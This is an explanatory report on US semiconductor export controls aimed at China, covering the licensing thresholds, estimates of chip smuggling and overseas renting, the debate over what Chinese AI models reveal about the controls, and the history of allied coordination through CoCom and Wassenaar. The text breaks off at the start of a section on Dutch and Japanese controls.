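# What Keeps US Semiconductor Export Controls Effective: Allied Alignment, Unilateral Reach and Black-Market Chip Sales

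## What is restricted, who makes it and how the rules work

Since October 2022, the United States has required sellers to get a government licence before selling China its most powerful AI chips or much of the equipment used to make them. Such rules, called export controls, forbid sellers to send listed goods, software or services abroad, or to named buyers, without government approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of them. BIS has rewritten the chip rules several times since 2022, mostly to tighten them, though it eased them for some chips in January 2026.

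The controls' official purpose is largely military. In the founding rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that it intended to limit China's ability to "obtain advanced computing chips" and to develop AI and supercomputers for uses contrary to US interests. The uses it named were designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speeding up military decisions, intelligence work and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The controls also cover civilian buyers. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and defence industry, had weakened older controls that depended on a seller knowing of a military use.

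Later statements of purpose are broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) says the controls aim to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare and to impair its development of a domestic chip industry. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed part of the policy, refers to keeping the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A policy could meet one of these goals and miss another.

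### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, each quickly, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does many thousands at once.

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers using enormous amounts of text, images or other data. Training a large model in the mid-2020s takes on the order of 10^26 operations. The Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, though in practice a large installation gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 working together would need about three months. Analysts often count different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents,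 a unit equal to the computing power of one H100.

Answering a query with a trained model takes far less computation than training it, but running a model can still require many chips, because a large model may not fit in one chip's memory and a popular service has to answer millions of people at once. These chips must constantly exchange results, so the connections between them affect how much useful work they do. The US also controls networking hardware for this purpose, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from the US research non-profit C4ADS.

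### Who makes what

Chip design is mostly American. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, credits Nvidia with 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google with 18 percent and Amazon with 11 percent. China's Huawei had a small but growing share. These figures group capacity by the company that designed the chips and do not show which country the chips are in. American companies also dominate the software used to design chips, and Synopsys and Cadence are the two largest suppliers.

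Nvidia, like most chip designers, owns no factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The chips Washington most wants to control are therefore mostly made outside the United States. It regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment.

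Memory comes mostly from South Korea. An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it sits idle while it waits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory chips, linking them with thousands of tiny vertical connections and placing the stack right beside the processor. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron of the United States. The market for the underlying memory chips is almost as concentrated. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a near monopoly of South Korean and US makers, which Chinese firms are trying to break.

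All these factories depend on chipmaking equipment. Factories build each chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and clean and inspect the wafer. A modern chip goes through many hundreds of these steps. ASML of the Netherlands dominates printing, which is called lithography. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, along with Tokyo Electron of Japan, lead in much of the rest.

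More than half of the value added in the chipmaking equipment industry in 2024 came from outside the United States. The US share was 41 percent, and Europe and Japan had 24 percent each, according to figures from the US chip industry's trade association, reproduced by the American Action Forum. The European share includes more than the Netherlands, and industry-wide shares don't show the steps where one company has no real competitor.

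### Two kinds of lithography

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and focuses the image on a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The most advanced of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and place a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, which is a large part of why it is so hard to build. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It also makes advanced DUV machines, as does Nikon of Japan.

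A factory without EUV can still print a fine layer with DUV by splitting the pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. Each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer working chips, at a higher price. Denying a country EUV therefore limits its production of advanced chips but does not prevent it. DUV machines, and the etching and deposition tools that the extra passes require, matter much more than their age would suggest.

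### How a control works

An exporter first looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of controlled items, which gives each type of item a code. The October 2022 rule created one code for advanced AI chips (3A090) and another for computers that contain them (4A090), so that a buyer cannot avoid the rule by ordering a server instead of a chip.

Whether a particular chip falls under the code depends on a performance threshold. In 2022 BIS set two conditions, one for processing speed and one for the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections, which it could legally sell. BIS concluded that such chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts in its analysis of the October 2023 revision. The revision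 dropped the connection test, kept the one for processing speed and added a new one for density, which left two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The multiplication keeps a designer from lowering the score by doing fewer operations on longer numbers.
- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It serves as a rough gauge of how advanced the chip is.

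Under the 2023 thresholds, a chip for data centres needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. These figures are about three times the 4,800 TPP and 5.92 density limits. CSET suggests that officials set the lower TPP limit because they worried about Chinese companies buying weaker chips in larger quantities, and that the density test let BIS restrict these chips without also covering old or discontinued models. BIS adds up everything on one circuit board, so splitting a powerful chip into several small ones on the same board doesn't avoid the limits. The rules are lighter for gaming chips, and for some products just below the thresholds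 the seller only has to notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

A threshold determines whether the seller must apply for a licence. BIS then judges the application under a review policy, which it can change without changing the threshold. For China, the policy on advanced chips was at first a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to agree. The January 2026 rule replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The H200 still needs a licence, but the exporter has a better chance of getting one.

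Licensing depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Since October 2023, the licence requirement has covered companies with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they operate. In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship H100s to Saudi Arabia for a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably grant one for a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud.

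BIS also names individual organisations on the Entity List. An exporter needs a licence to send them listed goods, often including goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely, and BIS usually refuses. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who goes on the list. The classic reason is weapons work, but there are others. Under a 2022 policy, for example, the committee can list a company because its government keeps preventing US officials from checking how the company uses American goods. The December 2024 package added 140 entries, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies.

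The list works by name, so a listed company may be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in September 2025 to extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Finally, the rules control use. A machine that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would otherwise let through needs a licence if it is going to a factory in China that makes advanced chips. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines these as processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer with three-dimensional transistors, working memory with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly the lines sit) of 18 nanometres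 or less, and storage memory with 128 layers or more. BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and reviews applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support advanced production at these sites, even if the goods are not American.

Many of the rules on use and users apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden purpose or party. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is likely, and the law attributes a single employee's awareness to the whole firm. But if a customer convincingly deceives the seller, the seller may not have broken any of these rules.

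### Why chips and equipment are different problems

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chipmaking equipment partly to protect its controls on chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes production inside China as another way to obtain the same computing power. But export controls work very differently on equipment than on chips.

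Chips are harder to control than the machines that make them, because they are produced by the million and are small enough to hide. Chipmaking machines are produced in small numbers and are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. For this reason, the CSIS analysts accept that restrictions on equipment are potentially effective, though they doubt that export controls can do much on their own. A stolen or diverted lithography machine is of limited use without the maker's engineers and spare parts, while a diverted GPU needs no such support. A customer in Beijing can also use a GPU over the internet without it ever leaving Malaysia.

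American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips, so US restrictions can cover most of what China would want to buy. But the Netherlands and Japan both make chipmaking equipment that China could use in place of, or together with, American tools. The same deposition tool may also serve a line making simple chips for cars, which the rules allow, or one making AI processors, which they do not. Only the factory's owner knows for certain which.

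Refusing a shipment of chips also takes effect sooner than refusing a machine. It reduces the computing power available to Chinese developers within months, whereas refusing a machine reduces what Chinese factories can produce some years later and does not affect the machines they already have. HBM is as easy to carry as any other chip but, like the machines, is made by only a handful of companies.

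### The main dates

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 17 October 2023: BIS rewrites the chip thresholds, adds equipment and extends the chip rules to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds HBM and 24 types of chipmaking equipment.
- 9 April 2025: the US government tells Nvidia (2025) that exports to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for that market, need a licence.
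- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that the H200 may go to China for a 25 percent fee to the US government, a policy that, as JD Supra reports, BIS wrote into its rules on 15 January 2026.
- 19 November 2026: an interim rule takes effect that, in the summary of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), requires licences for chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

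Two days before that last date, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

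## What it means for a chip control to work

BIS has given the controls several purposes since 2022, and people who disagree about whether they work are often measuring them against different ones. At least four separate claims go by the name of effectiveness:

- Denial: restricted goods do not reach China.
- Delay and cost: the goods reach China later, or buyers there pay more for them.
- Shortfall: China has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.
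- Capability: China's AI, or its military, is weaker as a result.

Denial is the easiest standard to test, and the chip controls have failed it. Under a strict definition, one smuggled server is enough to fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and press investigations, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

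The controls have done better at raising costs. Smuggled chips sell in China for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets between half and two-thirds as many. In one case in Epoch's database, a broker charged $103 million for about 2,000 chips with a list value of about $50 million. Chinese factories also face higher production costs. Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in August 2023, contained a Chinese-made processor more advanced than many observers had thought possible under the controls. But Mokhtari-Dizaji's *Chips and Consequences* recounts that analysts estimated fewer than half of the chips produced were usable, compared with 90 percent or more at leading foreign firms. For the same spending on wafers, that makes each working chip at least 1.8 times as expensive.

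A control can fail completely at denial and still leave China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents come to roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, about as much as the American developer xAI had. Together with the chips China bought legally or made itself, the total inside the country is about 8 percent. Before the controls, leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones, according to CSIS's early 2025 analysis, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. If they had kept that up with free access to Nvidia's products, they would probably hold a good deal more than 8 percent.

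Denial can also succeed without causing much of a shortfall. If customs officers stopped every restricted chip at China's border, but Chinese developers rented the same chips in Malaysia, the shortfall might be close to zero.

The capability claim matters most to Washington and is the hardest to establish. Developers can partly make up for missing chips with better algorithms or by learning from American models. Military uses also vary widely in how much computing they need. Software that steers a drone runs on a small chip, while simulating a hypersonic vehicle can occupy a supercomputer. Public tests of chatbots are weak evidence of military capability.

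### The world without controls

Shortfall and capability loss are both differences between the actual world and a world without controls, which nobody can observe. China's stock of AI chips has grown since 2022, but it could have grown whether the controls worked well, badly or not at all. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much either, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere. Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought far more chips in 2024 than they did in 2021.

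Similar spending in 2022 makes it likely that, without export controls, Chinese firms would have bought many more chips than they were able to, though how many more is a matter of judgement. CSIS thinks it "entirely possible" that China would by now be ahead of the United States in AI. This seems a stretch, because similar spending in 2022 does not imply that Chinese firms would have matched the hundreds of billions of dollars that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to spend in 2025.

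Nvidia has been able to sell every chip it could get made, so without controls, each additional chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere, most likely in the United States. The controls therefore widen the American lead by more than the number of chips kept from China suggests. If American firms hold 600 chips and Chinese firms 100, the ratio is six to one. Had 100 of the American chips gone to China instead, it would be 500 to 200, or two and a half to one. This effect weakens over time, because TSMC can build more factories if there are more buyers.

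However, Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy Huawei's chips if they could have bought Nvidia's freely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others have long argued that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance. If they are right, China would have fewer domestic chips without the controls, so the controls have reduced its total supply by less than the number of imports they prevented. But Beijing was pursuing independence in chips well before 2022, so the controls are only partly responsible for this shift.

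The Chinese government has also caused some of the shortage. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. Attributing the entire H20 shortage to US policy would overstate the effect of the controls.

Changes in the rules are the closest thing to an experiment on the controls' effects. While Nvidia could still sell China the A800 and H800, the slower chips it made for that market, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting that CSIS cites. By early 2024, within months of BIS blocking both chips, large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way. In the months when the H20 was off limits, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI uses in its estimate. Smuggling on this scale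 is evidence that the controls are keeping something valuable from Chinese buyers. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports a similar argument from China experts, who say Beijing would not need such operations if it had comparable technology. That seems right, though it doesn't establish how far short China's technology falls.

Another approach is to model alternative policies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In its strict scenario, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200, which raises the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast. In the permissive scenario,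 Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, and the advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 before falling by 2030 to 5 times with slow growth in Chinese production or 3 times with fast growth. Strict controls with fast Chinese production therefore produce about the same advantage in 2030 as permissive controls with slow production. Because both scenarios keep some controls, the model estimates what tightening would add but doesn't measure what the controls have achieved so far.

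### Counting China's computing power

The actual side of the comparison is easier to estimate. The computing power available to Chinese organisations comes from four sources:

China's computing power = licensed imports + domestic chips + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad

"Licensed imports" here includes chips that needed no licence at the time of sale, such as the H800 before October 2023. Licensing decisions determine the level of these imports, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit China's own chip production. Enforcement reduces smuggling, and only rules on remote access affect renting. The surge in smuggling during the H20 ban suggests that buyers who lose one source turn to another.

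Epoch AI provides enough to fill in the first three terms through 2025. It counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged smuggling cases and describes this as roughly a quarter of what China imported legally or produced itself. Legal imports and domestic chips together therefore come to about 1.2 million. The H20 accounts for some 220,000 of these, for which Chinese buyers paid almost $18 billion. To get the smuggled share, divide the smuggled amount by itself plus 1.2 million:

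| Estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Total inside China | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| High end | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The 1.2 million is a rounded figure. The cases in Epoch AI's database add up to about 282,000, and using that number raises each share by one or two percentage points. That change is small compared with the uncertainty about smuggling, which at the low end is a useful supplement to China's legal supply and at the high end is China's main source.

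Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their speed at 8-bit calculations, where the H20 is weak. But the H20 has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, so the count in H100-equivalents understates how useful legal imports were for serving users.

Other estimates of smuggling are broadly similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is well above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis figure is nearly a year more recent.

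None of these figures includes rented chips, which stay outside China and were mostly legal for Chinese companies to use until November 2026. Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, includes them in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) and concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power.

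Grunewald's estimate does not show a rise from Epoch AI's 35 percent, because it counts rented chips in both the part and the whole and describes November 2026 rather than the end of 2025. The two estimates can still serve as a rough check on each other. At Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, Chinese firms would need to rent 540,000 H100-equivalents abroad for smuggled and rented chips to match the 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, and so make up half of the total. At the low estimate, they would need to rent 910,000. The high estimate exceeds half without any renting, so it is hard to reconcile with Grunewald's conclusion unless China's legal or domestic supply grew a great deal during 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington began allowing them, so licensed sales contributed little to any such growth.

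Where China's computing power comes from matters as much as how much it has. The United States can cut off rented chips by changing a rule, as it began to do in November 2026, but it cannot cut off smuggled chips already running in a Chinese data centre or chips that Huawei made.

### Do strong Chinese models prove the controls failed?

Many commentators judge chip controls by results. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that CSIS judged broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had reported training V3, the model underlying R1, with 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, which 2,000 chips could supply in about two months. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million.

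The argument that followed has three premises: Chinese developers are close to the frontier, they got there with few advanced chips, and the restrictions pushed them to become efficient. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, stated the third most directly, writing that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. If all three hold, the controls have failed to reduce China's capability and may have raised it.

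The premise about few chips is the weakest. The $5.6 million covers one successful training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments before it, as DeepSeek's paper made clear. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before any controls. DeepSeek's H800s were also bought legally. BIS had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip it could legally sell to China, but Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s and turned the H100 into the H800 with only minor re-engineering. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China the following year, though not all were AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H100s that nobody could legally sell to China, and had spent $1.6 billion on servers.

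Later models raise the same doubts. According to The Cipher Brief, The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of banned chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, impressed many people in the industry, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that it cost much less to use than its American rivals. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that within weeks of the release, BIS was mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot also rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which the company disputes.

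It seems likely that the best Chinese models depended heavily on American chips, which developers rented, smuggled, or had bought before the rules tightened. That dependence is good evidence that advanced chips still matter, but it is a poor defence of the controls' record because it means a great many chips got through.

Export controls explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains. It designed some of its methods around the H800's slow connections, which it would have had less reason to do with better hardware. But every leading developer was already working on efficiency and had strong financial reasons to. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms improve AI threefold each year and that growth in computing resources adds a further 4.6-fold, for a combined factor of 13.8. DeepSeek's savings were in line with that trend. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies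 could apply them to far more chips. A developer's capability depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so an improvement that both sides adopt leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

That leaves the claim that Chinese models are close to the frontier, and here the measurements differ:

- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier.
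- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.
- DW, the German broadcaster, wrote in August 2026 that China had gone from trailing by up to five years to trailing by a few months.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the performance gap in October at about 3 percent, the smallest on record.
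- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

Two models can be 3 percent apart in test scores but eight months apart in capability, because when the leading systems all score near the top of a test, the last few points may represent most of a year's progress. CAISI's comparison over time also covers only publicly released models, so it misses any that developers keep for their own use.

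An eight-month lag can reflect a large deficit in chips when the field moves fast. At a combined growth rate of 13.8 times a year, a developer with the same algorithms as its rival but one-sixth of the computing power would reach any given level about eight months later. With one-twelfth, it would take about eleven months. The close match with CAISI's result is partly luck, since Rhodium Group's sixfold ratio compares whole countries and the growth rates date from early 2025. Still, by this calculation, doubling the American advantage in computing power might add only about three months to the lead.

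The value of a three-month lead depends on how one expects AI to develop. As Rhodium Group describes the debate, Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think AI may soon be able to build its own successors, in which case a lead of months could be decisive. Huang and others regard this as another step in normal development, and see more value in keeping China dependent on American chips.

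The strongest remaining reason to doubt the controls' effect on capability is distillation, in which developers train a model on a better model's answers and so acquire some of its abilities at much lower cost. CSIS considers the evidence that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models quite strong, in part because early versions of DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. They might also have picked this up from ChatGPT's writing on the internet, where it is common. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it derives from the United States, which includes both smuggled chips and distillation. If distillation accounts for much of what Chinese models can do, the controls could create a large shortfall in computing power and still have only a modest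 effect on capability.

### What Chinese developers say

Chinese AI companies have mostly described the chip shortage as a real constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

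The complaints became more specific in November 2026. On the 15th, DeepSeek began limiting its free service and told users in its app that it had insufficient computing power. It stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours and read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of a long file, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026). By contrast, DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks when it suspended new sign-ups in early 2025.

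Three days later Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company faced limits on both the computing power it rents and what it builds. He said training would inevitably suffer and the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer to arrive, as TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reported. *小微日活3000万* (2026), an account of the same call by the technology writer 卫夕指北, adds that running existing models and cloud revenue were unaffected for the time being. Growth in Tencent's cloud business had accelerated to 35 percent in the third quarter, partly because it was renting out GPUs.

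These statements deserve some weight, since a listed company gains little by telling investors that its next product will be late. They are weaker evidence about the cause. American developers also run short of chips. OpenAI, for example, had to limit use of GPT-4.5 in 2025 because it lacked GPUs. Managers can also use a shortage to excuse disappointing results. DeepSeek's limits began four days before the new American rule on renting took effect, so that rule cannot be the whole explanation, although suppliers may have pulled back in advance. Tencent's case is clearer because Lau was answering a question about the restrictions.

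Neither Tencent nor Alibaba expects the shortage to last. Tencent's Lau said Chinese chips would gradually take on more of the work of running models and computing efficiency was improving quickly each year. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

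## Why other supplier countries must hold back too

A US ban on selling a product to China keeps it from Chinese buyers only if nobody else will supply it. The United States can deny China the leading AI chips largely by itself, but it needs allied countries to help restrict chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, because so much of both comes from them.

Foreign availability means that a restricted buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier outside the controlling country. Under US export regulations, the foreign product must be of comparable quality, the buyer must be able to get it, and there must be enough of it to make the American control ineffective. A Japanese machine with a three-year waiting list might fail the last two tests. Backfilling occurs when the foreign supplier then takes the sales that the restricted supplier has given up.

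The remedy is allied alignment, in which supplier countries restrict sales of the same goods and services to the same buyers and enforce those rules. Two countries with identical control lists are not aligned if one of them approves every licence application.

### A factory's scarcest tool

A wafer has to pass through every essential step, so the step with the least capacity limits the whole factory:

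Q = min(K₁, K₂, …, Kₙ)

Here Q is the factory's output in wafers per month, and each K is the number of wafers it can put through one step, such as lithography or etching. Spare capacity at other steps cannot raise output above the smallest K. A new factory therefore cannot open if every capable supplier of machines for just one essential step refuses to sell to it. But if American companies withhold their machines for every step and foreign companies can replace them at each one, output need not fall.

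Suppose a planned factory needs 20 etching machines at $5 million each to process 10,000 wafers a month. An American and a Japanese company both make suitable machines and would normally split the order.

| Who withholds | American firm's revenue | Japanese firm's revenue | Factory output per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $50 million | $50 million | 10,000 wafers |
| American firm only | 0 | $100 million | 10,000 wafers |
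| American firm only, and the Japanese firm can build just 14 machines | 0 | $70 million | 7,000 wafers |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the American firm withholds, China loses some choice and perhaps pays more, while the Japanese firm gets an extra $50 million that it can spend on developing better machines. The American firm loses the same amount whether or not Japan joins. But joining now costs Japan twice as much, because its company has $100 million of sales to give up. The last supplier to hold back gives up the most sales, and its decision stops the factory. If both withhold, the companies that would have sold lithography and inspection machines to the same factory lose those orders too, even if their own governments restricted nothing.

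The table describes a new factory. An existing factory already has its machines, so a refusal to sell stops it from growing but reduces its output only as those machines break down. This is why stockpiling weakens a control and why spare parts and repairs matter so much.

EUV lithography is the easiest case for the model because ASML is the only supplier, so one government can reduce capacity for that step to zero. In 2019 the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced chip foundry, according to Reuters reporting cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China has never received an EUV machine. But a factory can make repeated DUV passes instead, and if that triples the number of passes, the same machines handle a third as many wafers. The scarce tool is then the immersion DUV machine, which uses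 water under the lens. ASML and Nikon are the only major foreign suppliers, so the Dutch and Japanese governments both have to withhold it.

Etching and deposition tools are harder to control. Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Tokyo Electron and several smaller companies, and China has its own toolmakers, such as Naura and AMEC. Engineers who switch suppliers have to retune the process for the new machine, which can take months. Still, if only the US refuses to sell, the result is mostly the one in the second row of the table.

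Even if denial at one step is enough, it makes sense to control several because any one control may fail. If denial had a 70 percent chance of holding at each of three steps, and the chances were independent, it would hold at one or more of them 97 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower because the same few governments control most of the steps, so the chances are not independent.

### CoCom and its weaker successor

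From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated such refusals through a permanent body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which kept common lists of goods that its members would not sell to communist countries. Its 17 members by the end were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no founding treaty, but exceptions to the lists needed unanimous consent, so any member could block another's sale.

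The system weakened when members disagreed about the threat. During the Korean War they adopted stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and most other members followed. The United States kept an almost complete embargo on China until 1971, while European and Japanese companies sold China much of what American companies could not.

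CoCom's best-known failure involved a product that all its members had agreed to withhold. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by Toshiba, delivered eight large milling machines to the Soviet Union, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, provided the computer controls. The machines could cut ship propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. To get export licences, the sellers had described them as simpler models that CoCom allowed. The deal, worth about $17 million, came to light after an employee of the trading company that arranged it wrote to CoCom in 1985.

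Members of Congress estimated that regaining the lost advantage would cost billions of dollars, but the damage is hard to measure. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter for years, partly because an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviets similar machines. Congress responded by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and Japan lengthened prison sentences for export offences and hired more licensing staff. CoCom's members had agreed on the list, but officials in Tokyo and Oslo were not checking what their companies shipped.

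CoCom's members also gave up little revenue by restricting exports, because the Soviet bloc was a small customer for most Western companies. Today's allies have more to lose because China is one of the largest customers of every major chip toolmaker.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Each government decides its own licences, and no member can veto another's sale. Adding an item to the common list requires every member's agreement and can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The founding document also rules out targeting any state or group of states. Because Russia can block any change, Wassenaar cannot produce controls aimed at China's chip industry, so these have to come from national laws and private deals between governments.

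### How the Dutch and Japanese controls came about

When the United States announced its controls in October 2022, American officials knew they were acting without the other supplier countries. One told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us." Washington then negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and reached an unpublished agreement with them early in 2023.

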